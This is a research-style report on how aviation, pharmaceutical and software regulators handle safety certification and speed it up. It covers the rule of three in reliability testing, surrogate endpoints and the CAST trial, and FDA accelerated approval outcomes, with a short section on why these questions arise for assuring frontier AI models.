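# How aviation, pharmaceuticals and software made safety certification faster, and what could transfer to AI

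## What safety certification is and where its time goes

Safety certification is a formal decision, by a public authority or someone acting on its behalf, that the evidence about a product meets a set standard. Airliners and new medicines need such a decision before they reach the public. This decision comes at the end of a longer process called assurance, which is the work of producing justified confidence that a product is acceptably safe. Engineers and scientists produce evidence such as trial data, test results, calculations and records of past use. Other people then review it, checking that it is sound and that it supports the claim of safety.

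Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, say that certification should deliver two judgements, how safe the system is and how confident anyone can be in that assessment. For example, an assessor might be 95% confident that an aircraft's rate of critical failure is below one in a billion per hour. A faster process can reduce that confidence even if the product remains just as safe.

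### Drugs, aircraft and industrial software

Drug regulators require companies to test new drugs and can block their sale. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, describe how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and similar agencies work. A company tests a new molecule on animals, then on people without the disease to look for basic toxicity (Phase I), then on patients to find out whether it works and what harm it does (Phases II and III). The company compiles the results and manufacturing data into a dossier, which the agency uses to decide whether the company may sell the drug. After approval, the agency often orders further trials, collects reports of adverse events, and can change the label or take the drug off the market.

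Aviation authorities approve the design of an aircraft type, and the manufacturer may then build many copies of it. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues this approval as a type certificate. A manufacturer that changes an approved design can apply for an amended certificate instead of a new one, according to *Aircraft Certification* (2022), a comparison by GAO, the auditors of the US Congress. The FAA's *How it Works* (2026) lists seven phases. Early on, the FAA sets the rules for the design, and the manufacturer plans how to show that the design meets each of them by test, analysis, inspection or simulation. The manufacturer then builds prototypes, which FAA staff inspect, and runs ground and flight tests. The FAA then issues the type certificate, and a separate certificate covers production. Bloomfield and Rushby note that the FAA certifies only aircraft,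 engines and propellers, not software, because the hazards of software depend on the aircraft it is in and what it does there. Authorities assess software as part of the aircraft, using guidance called DO-178C.

Software also runs trains, chemical plants and nuclear reactors. Its makers can test it, or they can prove mathematically that it meets a precise statement of what it must do (formal verification). Where a full proof isn't feasible, they combine weaker methods such as testing and manual review. How reliable the software must be depends on its job. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* reports that the computer system protecting the reactor at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, has a target failure probability of one in a thousand each time it is needed. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite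 a processor for urban trains whose failure probability must be below one in a trillion per hour.

### Where the time goes

Assurance takes time in three places: producing evidence, reviewing it, and redoing work when something turns out to be wrong.

Producing evidence usually takes the most time. Carpenter and Ezell observe that the main costs of drug regulation lie in the experiments before the agency's decision, rather than in the decision itself. Moy and Ledinot (2013) report in *Testing or Formal Verification* that aviation software projects can spend up to seven times more on verification, the checking of software against its requirements, than on other development work. These findings concern cost rather than time, though long trials and large test campaigns increase both.

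Redoing work is harder to predict. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of engineers who add a fire suppression system to an electronics bay. The system can itself fail, which creates a new hazard, so the engineers must repeat the analysis until it stops changing. One late part can also hold up everything else. The Boeing 777-9 first flew in 2020, but Dexter (2026), in *Boeing 777-9 впервые поднялся в воздух ещё в 2020 году*, reported that its tests had slipped to 2027. *Boeing meldet neue Verzögerungen bei der 777X*, on airliners.de, attributed the delay to the outstanding approval of its engines. By November 2026, Aviation Week's *Where Is The Boeing 777X?* was predicting another delay.

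Drug regulators, aviation authorities and software engineers have found six main ways to save time, and these act on different parts of it.

| Method | Effect on the time |
|---|---|
| Judging a product by an early measurement (in medicine, a surrogate endpoint) | Shortens the production of evidence, because the trial can end sooner |
| Approving provisionally | Moves some of the evidence to after the approval; the total work stays much the same |
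| Speeding or delegating review | Shortens review |
| Matching evidence to danger | Cuts evidence and review for parts whose failure would do little harm |
| Replacing tests with proofs | Cuts some testing, and some redoing, because a computer can run a proof again after a change |
| Reusing old evidence | Cuts the production of evidence for a similar product, and redoing after a change |

How much time any of these saves depends on where the bottleneck is. Doubling an agency's reviewers does little to speed up approval of a drug whose trials last for years.

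### The two errors

An authority that decides on incomplete evidence can approve something harmful, or reject or delay something good. For the statistical testing of software, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* uses the usual symbols for these errors, with α as the probability of rejecting a good system and β as the probability of accepting a bad one. With a fixed amount of evidence, the authority can lower one probability only by raising the other. For example, if it demands a cleaner record before approval, fewer bad products pass but more good ones fail. Gathering more evidence can lower both probabilities, but it takes time.

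Wrongly approving a product is easier to detect than wrongly delaying one. After the FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX, two crashes killed 346 people, according to GAO, and investigators could review the certification to find out what had gone wrong. When an agency takes an extra year to approve a medicine that works, nobody can identify which of the patients who died that year it would have saved. An official who fears blame therefore has a reason to delay, while the company tends to favour an earlier launch. Carpenter and Ezell expect a regulator to set a higher bar for launch than the company would set for itself, which gives the company a reason to test more than it otherwise would.

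Speed alone is therefore a poor measure of a certification method. An authority that lowers its standards approves beneficial products sooner, but it also approves more harmful ones. If it instead gets the same evidence sooner, or learns more from each test, it shortens the delay without approving more harmful products.

The 737 MAX also shows a limit of faster checking. Bloomfield and Rushby trace its crashes to a hazard that the safety analysis did not deal with, a fault in a single sensor that measured the angle of the airflow. They say that no modern aircraft has crashed because engineers failed to verify a system against its safety requirements, and that the mistakes were in the requirements. Checking against the same requirements more quickly would therefore still have missed the sensor fault.

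### Why testing alone is slow

The obvious way to gain confidence in a product is to run it many times and count the failures. When the failures in question are rare, this takes a very large number of runs, even if every one of them succeeds. Suppose that each trial fails independently with probability p. The chance that n trials in a row all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who wants to claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p needs a clean run so long that, if the rate really were p, it would have had at most a 5% chance of happening:

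(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, so the answer is about 3/p. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) uses the rule in reverse to show surgeons that after n operations without a certain complication, the true risk could still be as high as 3/n.

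For a failure rate of one in a thousand, the rule gives 3,000 trials, which is feasible. Engineers could test a protection system like the one at Sizewell B in 3,000 simulated emergencies, and a large drug trial can treat 3,000 patients. But if none of those patients has a fatal reaction, the trial rules out only rates above one in a thousand. At a rate just under that, a drug with a million users could kill nearly a thousand of them.

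Aircraft have a far harder target. Under the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a catastrophic failure condition, one that would normally destroy the aircraft and kill several people, should have an average probability on the order of one in a billion per flight hour or less. The figure goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s British officials put severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that faults in the design of aircraft systems caused a tenth of them, which left an allowance of one in ten million. They then assumed that an aircraft had no more than a hundred ways to fail catastrophically and divided the allowance equally among them, which gave one in a billion for each. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one-in-ten chance of suffering one such failure from a single system over 30 years.

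By the rule of three, demonstrating a failure rate of one in a billion per hour takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years. A thousand aircraft flying continuously would need 342 years. Butler and Finelli used a stricter target of one in a billion for a whole ten-hour flight. They found that the first failure would take 1.14 million years on average with one unit on test, or 114 years with 10,000 units. They add that budgets for such expensive systems rarely allow more than ten test units.

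Running the tests faster helps only in special cases. Butler and Finelli calculate that 1.32 years of testing would meet the same target if a system received one input a day and each input took a tenth of a second to test. Flight control software receives about ten or more inputs a second, so testing at that speed would save no time. Someone also has to check that each output is correct, which can take longer than producing it.

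A failure partway through testing makes it take even longer. Littlewood and Wright explain that in safety-critical work, engineers must find and remove the fault, then complete another run without failures. The earlier run tested a different version of the program, and a bad repair can do more damage than the original fault. The remaining faults also become harder to find. In the test records of one command and control system, Littlewood and Strigini found that total testing time had grown almost twelvefold while the estimated time to the next failure had grown less than fourfold.

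They also worked out that someone who starts with no opinion about a program, and watches it run for 1,000 hours without a failure, can give only even odds that it will run for another 1,000 without one. To give even odds on a billion hours, the observer must watch for a billion hours or have other strong reasons for confidence. The FAA accepts that exhaustive testing of complex systems may be impossible or impractical, and lets manufacturers rely instead on disciplined development, with more rigour where a malfunction would do more harm.

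### Why the question arises for AI

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Before releasing one, developers usually run evaluations, which are tests of what the model can do or tends to do. They can also write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Bloomfield and Rushby were among the first to propose such cases, for other kinds of critical systems.

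There is less time to certify an AI model than an aircraft. Under US regulations, as reproduced on the website CustomsMobile, an application to certify a transport aircraft stays valid for five years, or longer if the manufacturer can justify it. Leading AI developers release new models months apart. If assurance took two years, most users would have moved to newer models by the time it was complete.

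Competition adds to the pressure for faster assurance. A developer that waits loses customers and some of its lead over rivals, while much of the benefit of a safer model goes to other people. A government that imposes a long wait may fear giving an advantage to a state whose developers do not wait. Drug companies accept years of trials partly because the law holds their competitors to the same requirement. Where no rule binds all the competitors, developers are most likely to skip assurance when it is slow, so a quicker method that achieves somewhat less may protect more people in practice. But a developer could also present a certificate from a quick method as proof of more than the evidence supports, which would lead to a harmful approval sooner.

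One advantage of testing AI is that computers can question many copies of a model at once. Three million trials without a failure, enough to support a failure rate below one in a million, may therefore be feasible if software can grade the answers. However, Littlewood and Strigini stress that tests predict later reliability only if the test cases are statistically representative of real use. The developer of a general-purpose model does not know all the places where customers will deploy it. Some users will also deliberately search for inputs that make the model fail, and a random sample of ordinary questions contains few of those. No one understands in detail how a trained model works inside, and Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that tests from the outside, such as random testing and simulated attacks, provide very low confidence.

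## Judging a drug by a surrogate endpoint

Trials of drugs for slow diseases last for years because investigators must wait until enough patients relapse, have a heart attack or die. Investigators can finish sooner if they measure a surrogate endpoint, which changes earlier and predicts those events. For example, a company can show within months that a drug lowers cholesterol, while showing that it prevents heart attacks takes years. The early result is useful only if lowering cholesterol with that drug does prevent heart attacks. Statisticians have spent decades working out how to tell whether it does without running the long trial.

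### Types of endpoint

The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *Glossary* (2016) defines the terms American regulators use. A biomarker is a measured characteristic of the body, such as blood pressure, that indicates the state of a disease or the effect of a treatment. A clinical endpoint is a direct measure of how patients feel, function or survive. A surrogate endpoint is a biomarker used in a trial in place of a clinical endpoint.

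An intermediate clinical endpoint directly measures how patients feel or function, and investigators can observe it earlier than death or irreversible harm. Trials of heart failure devices, for example, can measure how much exercise patients tolerate. Being able to exercise for longer benefits patients even if they don't live longer, whereas lower cholesterol, a surrogate endpoint, benefits them only if their risk of a heart attack falls too.

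People differ on which endpoints count as surrogates and which as clinical endpoints. The distance a patient can walk in six minutes measures how the patient functions, yet *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026) classifies it as an unvalidated surrogate. Progression-free survival, the time until a patient's cancer grows or the patient dies, combines a scan reading with a clinical endpoint, death.

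Regulators also grade surrogates by the evidence behind them. According to the FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *Validated Surrogate Endpoint* (2016), a validated surrogate needs a clear biological mechanism and, usually, several randomized trials in which the effect on the surrogate predicted the effect on the clinical outcome. A company can use a validated surrogate to get ordinary approval without measuring the clinical benefit. A "reasonably likely" surrogate has a strong biological or epidemiological rationale but too little clinical data. It can support accelerated approval, but the company must confirm the benefit later.

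### Prentice's criteria

The statistician Ross Prentice gave the first influential definition of a valid surrogate in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (1989). He required that a test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome, and then looked for conditions that would guarantee this.

Buyse and Molenberghs (1998), in *Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments*, write his conditions in a compact form. Let Z be the treatment, S the surrogate and T the true outcome, and let f(T | Z) be the distribution of outcomes among patients who receive treatment Z. The conditions are:

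- f(T | Z) ≠ f(T): the treatment changes the outcome.
- f(S | Z) ≠ f(S): the treatment changes the surrogate.
- f(T | S) ≠ f(T): patients with different values of the surrogate have different outcomes.
- f(T | S, Z) = f(T | S): among patients with the same value of the surrogate, the outcome doesn't depend on the treatment.

The last of these, the independence condition, means that the treatment affects the outcome only through the surrogate. Suppose that S is 1 for patients with a high reading and 0 for everyone else, and that T is death. If the independence condition holds, the probability of death under treatment Z is

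P(death | Z) = P(death | S=1) × P(S=1 | Z) + P(death | S=0) × P(S=0 | Z)

The two death rates on the right are the same for the drug and the placebo, so only the share of patients with a high reading can differ. Subtracting the placebo equation from the drug equation gives

change in deaths = [P(death | S=1) − P(death | S=0)] × [P(S=1 | drug) − P(S=1 | placebo)]

If patients with high readings die at a different rate from patients with low readings, the first bracket isn't zero. The drug then changes the death rate if and only if it changes the share of patients with high readings, which is what Prentice required.

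The guarantee can fail when the surrogate has three or more values. In an example by Buyse and Molenberghs, a treatment moves patients out of the middle category into both the best and the worst. All the conditions that involve the surrogate hold, but 56% of patients have a bad outcome with or without the treatment.

Prentice's definition also makes a surrogate specific to the treatments being compared. He suggested that blood pressure might serve as a surrogate for heart disease when comparing drugs that lower blood pressure, but probably not when comparing drugs that lower cholesterol. Similarly, how much people smoke could help to judge a campaign against smoking, but would be useless for judging a pill meant to prevent lung cancer in smokers.

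### Why correlation is not enough

Many surrogates are proposed because patients with worse readings have worse outcomes. A drug could still improve the readings without helping any patient.

A hypothetical disease has a mild and a severe form that doctors can't tell apart. Within five years, 10% of patients with the mild form and 40% of those with the severe form die. A blood marker is usually high in the severe form but doesn't contribute to death. Investigators give 1,000 patients a placebo and 1,000 a drug. Each group has 500 patients with each form. On placebo, the marker is high in 400 of the severe patients and 100 of the mild ones. The drug halves both numbers and has no other effect.

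| | Placebo | Drug |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a high marker | 500 | 250 |
| Deaths among them | 170 (34%) | 85 (34%) |
| Patients with a normal marker | 500 | 750 |
| Deaths among them | 80 (16%) | 165 (22%) |
| All deaths | 250 (25%) | 250 (25%) |

The marker correlates with death in both groups. An analyst who knew only the death rates on placebo would put them into the formula above, get (0.34 − 0.16) × (0.25 − 0.50) = −0.045, and expect the drug to prevent 45 deaths per 1,000 patients, but it prevents none. The independence condition fails because patients with a normal marker die more often on the drug (22%) than on placebo (16%). Their death rate is higher on the drug because they include 200 severe patients whose readings the drug made normal but who are as ill as before.

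In this example the severity of the disease is a confounder, a factor that influences both the marker and the outcome. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) gives two other reasons why a drug's effect on a surrogate may not predict its effect on the outcome. A drug can affect survival directly, for instance through a toxic effect unrelated to the surrogate. Doctors can also react to the surrogate. If they give stronger treatment to patients whose tumours have not responded, those patients may live as long as the others, so that the drug with the better early results shows no survival advantage.

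### Testing a surrogate across many trials

An investigator could try to check the independence condition directly with data from a completed trial. Buyse and Molenberghs did this with 190 patients who had macular degeneration, which destroys sight. They asked whether losing two lines on an eye chart within six months could stand in for losing three lines within a year. The drug in the trial, interferon-alpha, was harmful. On the drug, 54% of patients lost three lines, against 38% on placebo. The data passed the usual statistical tests for all of Prentice's conditions. Yet among patients who had not lost two lines by six months, 9 of 40 on the drug (23%) and 9 of 65 on placebo (14%) went on to lose three. In a trial this small, that gap could easily be due to chance, but it could also be real. The independence condition requires that there be no difference, and a test that fails to find one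 does not prove this.

Statisticians therefore turned to a more practical test, which uses many past trials that measured both the surrogate and the outcome. As *Surrogate endpoints in oncology* explains, each trial supplies one point on a graph, with the treatment's effect on the surrogate on the horizontal axis and its effect on the outcome on the vertical axis. In cancer research these effects are usually hazard ratios, the rate of events on the new treatment divided by the rate on the old one, so 0.8 means a rate 20% lower. The analyst fits a line through the points and calculates R², the share of the variation in effects on the outcome that the line accounts for. R² ranges from 0, where the effect on the surrogate is no help in predicting the effect on the outcome, to 1, where it predicts it exactly.

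This is called trial-level validation. Unlike correlation across patients, it compares randomized groups, so it measures what happens to the outcome when a treatment changes the surrogate. The imaginary trial above would be a point with a large effect on the marker and none on deaths. Several such trials, with drugs that changed the marker by different amounts, would form a flat line.

The required R² is a matter of judgement. German assessors use the correlation coefficient r, the square root of R² with a sign. According to *Surrogate threshold effect based on a meta-analysis for the predictive value*, they treat a surrogate as valid if the lower confidence limit of r exceeds 0.85, and draw no conclusion from it if the upper limit is below 0.7. In other cases, they ask how large an effect on the surrogate a trial must show to safely predict a benefit on the true outcome. For progression-free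 survival in advanced colorectal cancer, an early analysis put this threshold at a hazard ratio of 0.77, so a drug that slowed progression by only 10% would not have qualified.

A single trial that finds an effect on a surrogate but not on deaths doesn't by itself refute the surrogate. *Evaluating the basis for use of advanced stage as a surrogate endpoint* describes simulated trials of cancer screening, of which 76% detected an effect on the number of advanced cancers but only 37% detected one on deaths from cancer. Deaths are rarer than advanced cancers, so a trial can easily miss a real reduction in them.

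### Viral load and cholesterol

The amount of HIV in the blood, called the viral load, is among the most successful surrogates. The virus causes the disease, and antiretroviral drugs work by stopping it from multiplying, so nearly all of their benefit comes from lowering the viral load. The FDA accepts a fall in viral load as a validated surrogate for control of the disease. Early AIDS researchers had hoped to use counts of CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys, as a surrogate. Buyse and Molenberghs report that these counts helped doctors follow the disease but were of limited value for predicting whether a treatment would improve clinical outcomes.

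LDL cholesterol is further from the outcome, since it contributes to heart attacks over decades and is only one of several causes. The evidence for using it as a surrogate is strong because drugs that lower it in different ways also prevent heart attacks. Statins reduce the liver's production of cholesterol, ezetimibe reduces its absorption from food, and PCSK9 inhibitors help the liver remove it from the blood. The FDA-NIH group lists all three among the drugs that regulators have approved on this surrogate.

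Even so, cholesterol is not a reliable surrogate for every treatment that lowers it. Hormone replacement therapy with oestrogen and progestin lowers cholesterol, but it increased the number of cardiac events when investigators tested it against a placebo. Doctors had long assumed that it would protect the heart. The therapy may have made blood more likely to clot, a risk that a cholesterol test can't detect. Prentice had warned that a surrogate's validity can depend on the treatment, which is why a surrogate validated for one class of drugs needs fresh evidence for a new one.

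### One surrogate in different cancers

In cancer, the outcome that matters most is usually survival, and the surrogates are signs that the tumour has shrunk, come back or grown. Buyse and colleagues collected the trial-level results for several of these surrogates.

| Patients | Surrogate and outcome | Trials (patients) | R² (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced colorectal cancer, older trials | Progression-free survival for overall survival | 10 (1,744) | 0.98 (0.88–1.00) |
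| Advanced colorectal cancer, newer trials | Progression-free survival for overall survival | 22 (16,762) | 0.46 (0.24–0.68) |
| Operable breast cancer, drugs before surgery | No cancer left at surgery for survival without relapse or other events | 12 (11,955) | 0.03 (0.00–0.25) |
| Early HER2-positive breast cancer, drugs after surgery | Disease-free survival for overall survival | 8 (21,480) | 0.85 (0.67–1.00) |

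In operable breast cancer, patients with no cancer left at surgery had less than half the rate of later relapse or other events than other patients had (a hazard ratio of 0.44), so the measurement helps doctors predict how a patient will do. But a drug's effect on how many patients reached that state barely predicted its effect on later events. The trials compared very different treatments in a mixture of tumour types, so the surrogate might work better in a narrower group, but nobody could infer that from the correlation across patients.

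Burzykowski, Buyse and Piccart-Gebhart (2008) pooled 11 trials with 3,953 patients who had metastatic breast cancer, meaning cancer that had spread to other organs. Patients who went longer without their cancer progressing also tended to live longer. But the effects of treatment on progression correlated poorly with its effects on survival, and the confidence limits were too wide for the study to validate progression-free survival as a surrogate or rule it out. The FDA had already relied on progression-free survival to approve Avastin for this disease, and later withdrew the approval.

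Institute for Progress' *Proxy Praxis* (2025) contrasts breast cancer with advanced colorectal cancer, where it calls progression-free survival highly predictive of overall survival. That fairly describes the older trials, in which fluorouracil-based drugs were the only treatment available to patients whose cancer had progressed. The relationship is much weaker in the newer trials. Buyse and colleagues suggest that one cause may be that patients now have more treatments to choose from after progression. If patients in both trial groups later receive other effective drugs, their survival depends less on the drug they took first. A surrogate can therefore lose its validity as treatments improve, even if the disease and the measurement stay the same.

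Only progression-free survival in the older colorectal trials passes the German rule on correlation. Disease-free survival in early HER2-positive breast cancer narrowly fails, because the lower limit for its R² is 0.67, equivalent to an r of about 0.82. Buyse and colleagues still consider it good enough for trials of similar treatments, though their analysis left out one trial whose results were far from the rest.

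### How much time a surrogate saves

Early HER2-positive breast cancer also shows why people accept these risks. A trial's precision depends mainly on the number of events, such as relapses or deaths, that the investigators observe. Suppose a trial has 1,000 patients and needs 200 events. Buyse and colleagues estimate from the survival curves in their pooled data that about 72 months pass before 20% of patients have relapsed or died, and about 156 months before 20% have died. Investigators who count both relapses and deaths could therefore analyse the trial after about six years, instead of about 13 if they counted only deaths. If the drug works, patients diagnosed in the seven years between could benefit from it.

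Surrogates can also make a trial smaller. Every patient has a cholesterol level, so a few hundred patients may be enough to show that a drug lowers it. But if only 2% of patients have a heart attack each year, a trial that counts heart attacks needs thousands of patients.

This saving has to be weighed against the time it takes to validate the surrogate. Trial-level validation requires a set of long trials that measured the clinical outcome, the kind of trial the surrogate is supposed to replace. A surrogate therefore saves no time for the first drugs of a kind, only for later ones. Even when the trials already exist, validation can be slow. In 2013, researchers began an effort to qualify bone density as a surrogate for osteoporosis trials. The Institute for Progress reports that the FDA accepted it only in December 2025, although no new trials were needed.

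Many surrogates that regulators accept have never passed such a test. The same organisation cites a 2024 review of 37 surrogates for chronic diseases other than cancer. For 22, the reviewers found no published analysis that pooled trials to compare effects on the surrogate with effects on patients. Of the other 15, only three showed consistently strong associations. The FDA itself ranks surrogates below direct evidence. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) notes that the agency's draft prefers a clinical endpoint "when feasible".

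### The CAST trial

The best-known failure of a surrogate involved drugs for irregular heartbeats. Heart attack survivors often have extra beats that start in the lower chambers of the heart. According to the FDA-NIH group, having more than ten an hour is a strong predictor of sudden death. Several drugs suppress the extra beats, so it seemed reasonable that they would also prevent deaths.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this in heart attack survivors who had at least six extra beats an hour and few or no symptoms. *Preliminary report (1989)* describes how the investigators first gave each patient one or more of three drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine, and used a portable heart monitor to see whether the extra beats stopped. By March 1989 they had tried this in 2,309 patients and succeeded in 1,727, or 75%. They randomly assigned only those 1,727 to an active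 drug or a placebo, so a drug had already had the desired effect on the surrogate in everyone they compared.

After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died (7.7%), against 22 of the 725 on the matching placebo (3.0%). The risk of death was 2.5 times as high on the drugs (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5). Non-fatal cardiac arrests and deaths from irregular heartbeats, both of which the drugs were supposed to prevent, were 3.6 times as common. The investigators stopped this part of the trial.

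In the final count, 63 of the 755 patients on the two drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo, according to NEJM Journal Watch. That is about one additional death for every 21 patients treated. Disturbed rhythm did not account for all the additional deaths, since 17 patients on the drugs died of other heart problems, mostly shock after another heart attack or chronic heart failure, compared with five on placebo. The investigators could not explain how the drugs caused the deaths. They continued the trial with moricizine, which also turned out to raise mortality.

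If the investigators had measured only the extra heartbeats, they would have recorded a success in three-quarters of patients. More data on heart rhythm would not have corrected this, because the error was in assuming that suppressing the extra beats would save lives. The investigators discovered the error within a year by comparing deaths among treated patients with deaths in a placebo group.

Doctors can also read too much into CAST, because a finding of harm, like a finding of benefit, depends on the patients and the drug. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a recent review, points out that the trial covered a narrow group of high-risk patients after a heart attack, and that doctors have since applied its result to many other heart conditions without direct evidence.

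### Why a surrogate of benefit says little about harm

A drug's developers choose the route by which it should help and can look for a surrogate on that route, but the drug can cause harm by any route. Prentice noted that tumour shrinkage cannot replace survival in a comparison of cancer treatments that differ in life-threatening toxicity, because such toxicity does not act through the tumour. If the drug in the numerical example had also killed 30 patients by poisoning their livers, deaths would have risen from 250 to 280, while the marker would have improved by the same amount.

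A shorter, smaller trial is also less likely to reveal harms. If 3,000 patients take a drug for five years, the trial covers 15,000 patient-years. By the rule of three, if nobody suffers a certain harm in that time, its rate is probably below one in 5,000 a year. A surrogate trial that follows 300 patients for six months covers 150 patient-years, so the same result would suggest only that the rate is below one in 50 a year. The trial is also unlikely to detect any harm that takes more than six months to develop. Part of the time saved therefore comes from collecting less evidence about safety, even if the surrogate predicts the benefit perfectly.

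Whether this matters depends on what patients stand to lose. For someone with a cancer that is usually fatal within a year, a rare toxic effect may add little to the danger. The patients in CAST had few symptoms, and only 3.5% of those on placebo died during the trial, so even an effective drug could have prevented few deaths, and its toxic effects could easily outweigh that benefit. The appetite suppressant dexfenfluramine was a similar case. The FDA approved it on the argument that the benefits of weight loss would outweigh the drug's risks. The risks proved greater than the pre-approval trials had indicated, and its makers withdrew it.

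Regulators have surrogates for particular harms. The FDA-NIH group mentions Hy's law, a pattern in liver blood tests that predicts severe liver damage, and a lengthened QT interval on the electrocardiogram, which predicts a dangerous heart rhythm. Both let a company detect a danger before anyone dies of it. But each covers a single harm already known from earlier drugs, so a new drug with normal results on both could still cause other kinds of damage.

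## Approving a drug before its benefit is confirmed

Since 1992, the FDA has been able to grant accelerated approval to drugs based on surrogate endpoints that nobody has validated. The surrogate must be reasonably likely to predict a benefit, and the company completes a longer confirmatory trial while the drug is on sale. Patients get effective drugs sooner this way, but some drugs that don't work also stay on sale until the FDA or the company withdraws them.

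### From approval to conversion or withdrawal

The FDA created the accelerated approval pathway by regulation, in response to the AIDS epidemic. The original rule, *Accelerated Approval of New Drugs for Serious or Life-Threatening Illnesses* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011), covers drugs that treat a serious or life-threatening illness and give patients a meaningful benefit over existing treatments, for instance by working in people whom those treatments don't help. Congress later put the pathway into statute. The present text, *Expedited approval of drugs for serious or life-threatening diseases or conditions* (U.S. Code), requires the FDA to also consider how severe and how common the disease is and whether patients have alternatives.

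The company must first show in well-controlled trials that the drug changes a surrogate or an intermediate clinical endpoint. Beakes-Read, Neisser and colleagues (2022) point out in *Analysis of FDA's Accelerated Approval Program Performance December 1992–December 2021* that the FDA applies the same standard of evidence to this effect as in an ordinary approval. The additional uncertainty is whether the effect leads to a clinical benefit.

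For cancer drugs, the trials at this stage are usually small. Tibau, Cliff and colleagues (2025), in *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval*, examined the main trials behind 133 cancer indications (approved uses of a drug). The median trial had 130 patients. Of the trials, 68% had no control group, and 84% judged the drug by its response rate, the share of patients whose tumours shrank by a set amount. Tumours rarely shrink without treatment, so doctors can credit a response to the drug even without a control group. They need a control group to tell whether the drug extends survival, because some patients would have lived just as long without it. By the rule of three, a trial of 130 patients could also miss a harm that affects 2% of patients.

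Confirmatory trials are usually larger than the trials that supported the accelerated approval. *Comparison of Duration of Postapproval vs Pivotal Trials for Therapeutic Agents*, which covers approvals from 2009 to 2018, gives a median of 520 patients per indication for confirmatory trials and 164 for the earlier ones. If the confirmatory trial shows a clinical benefit, the FDA converts the accelerated approval into an ordinary one. If it doesn't, the FDA can ask the company to withdraw the indication, though the drug stays on sale for any other approved indications. Under the 1992 rule, a company that refused was entitled to a hearing before the FDA could withdraw the indication itself.

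Under the 1992 rule, confirmatory trials would "usually" be under way at the time of approval, but companies could start them later. Critics worried that the pathway would fill the market with drugs that had no clinical benefit. The FDA replied that it did not expect many such drugs, because the rule covered only serious illnesses and required good reasons for trusting the surrogate.

### Three decades of approvals

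Beakes-Read and colleagues, who work for the drug company Amgen, followed all 278 accelerated approvals from December 1992 to December 2021. By the end of that period, the FDA had converted half of them to full approval, in a median of 3.2 years. Companies or the FDA had withdrawn 12%, and 38% were still awaiting a result.

| Year of approval | Approvals | Converted (median time) | Withdrawn (median time) | Still open at end of 2021 |
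|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1992–2001 | 52 | 44 (3.9 years) | 6 (10.4 years) | 2 |
| 2002–2011 | 59 | 44 (4.1 years) | 12 (9.7 years) | 3 |
| 2012–2021 | 167 | 51 (2.3 years) | 14 (3.5 years) | 102 |

Most of the approvals in the first decade were for infectious diseases, mainly HIV, while 83% of those in the last were for cancer. The total has since grown to 344 as of December 2024, according to Friends of Cancer Research's *30+ Years of Accelerated Approval*. By then the FDA had converted 189 of them to regular approval, 45 had been withdrawn, and 110 remained open.

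The short times in the table's last row are partly an effect of the cut-off date. A drug approved in 2019 could count as withdrawn by 2021 only if its withdrawal took less than three years, and slower cases from the same year were still open. The medians for recent approvals will therefore probably rise as more cases close. *Trends in time to withdrawal and full approval* (Jenei, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) compared cancer indications from 1992–2013 with those from 2014–2024. The median time to conversion fell from 4.3 to 2.3 years, and the median time to withdrawal fell from 9.5 to 3.2 years. *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) examined cancer drugs approved between 2013 and 2017, most of which had enough time to reach an outcome. It also found that withdrawals became faster, but that conversions slowed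 from 1.6 to 3.6 years.

The number of confirmatory trials that count as late depends on whether one uses the original deadline or a later one agreed with the FDA. Of the 30 approvals that had been open for longer than 3.2 years, Beakes-Read and colleagues classed 22 as on time, but the FDA had agreed to later dates for 12 of those, for reasons that included the COVID-19 pandemic and cancers that progressed more slowly than expected. Government inspectors, who used the original dates, found in 2022 that 35 of 104 drugs with unfinished trials had fallen behind, as Kaltenboeck and colleagues recount. Companies have little financial reason to hurry, since they can sell the drug during the trial and may lose approval for that use when it ends.

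### How many cancer drugs proved beneficial

Conversion means that the FDA was satisfied, but not necessarily that patients lived longer or felt better. Liu and colleagues checked whether confirmatory trials had shown an improvement in overall survival or quality of life. They used public FDA data to identify 129 cancer indications with accelerated approvals from 2013 to 2023, and singled out the 46 from 2013 to 2017, which had more than five years of follow-up.

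Only 20 of the 46 indications (43%) had shown a gain in at least one of the two outcomes. Another 19 (41%) had not, and results for the remaining seven (15%) were not yet available. Yet the FDA had converted 29 of the 46 to regular approval, including at least nine without a demonstrated gain in either outcome. Ten indications had been withdrawn.

The researchers found that the FDA based 19 of the 48 conversions in the full group of 129 on overall survival, 21 on progression-free survival and seven on response rates. It made the remaining one despite a negative confirmatory trial. A company could therefore confirm one surrogate with another, or even with the same one. The share of conversions based on response rates may be rising. According to Advisory Board (2024), it was 37% from 2021 to 2023 and zero from 2013 to 2020.

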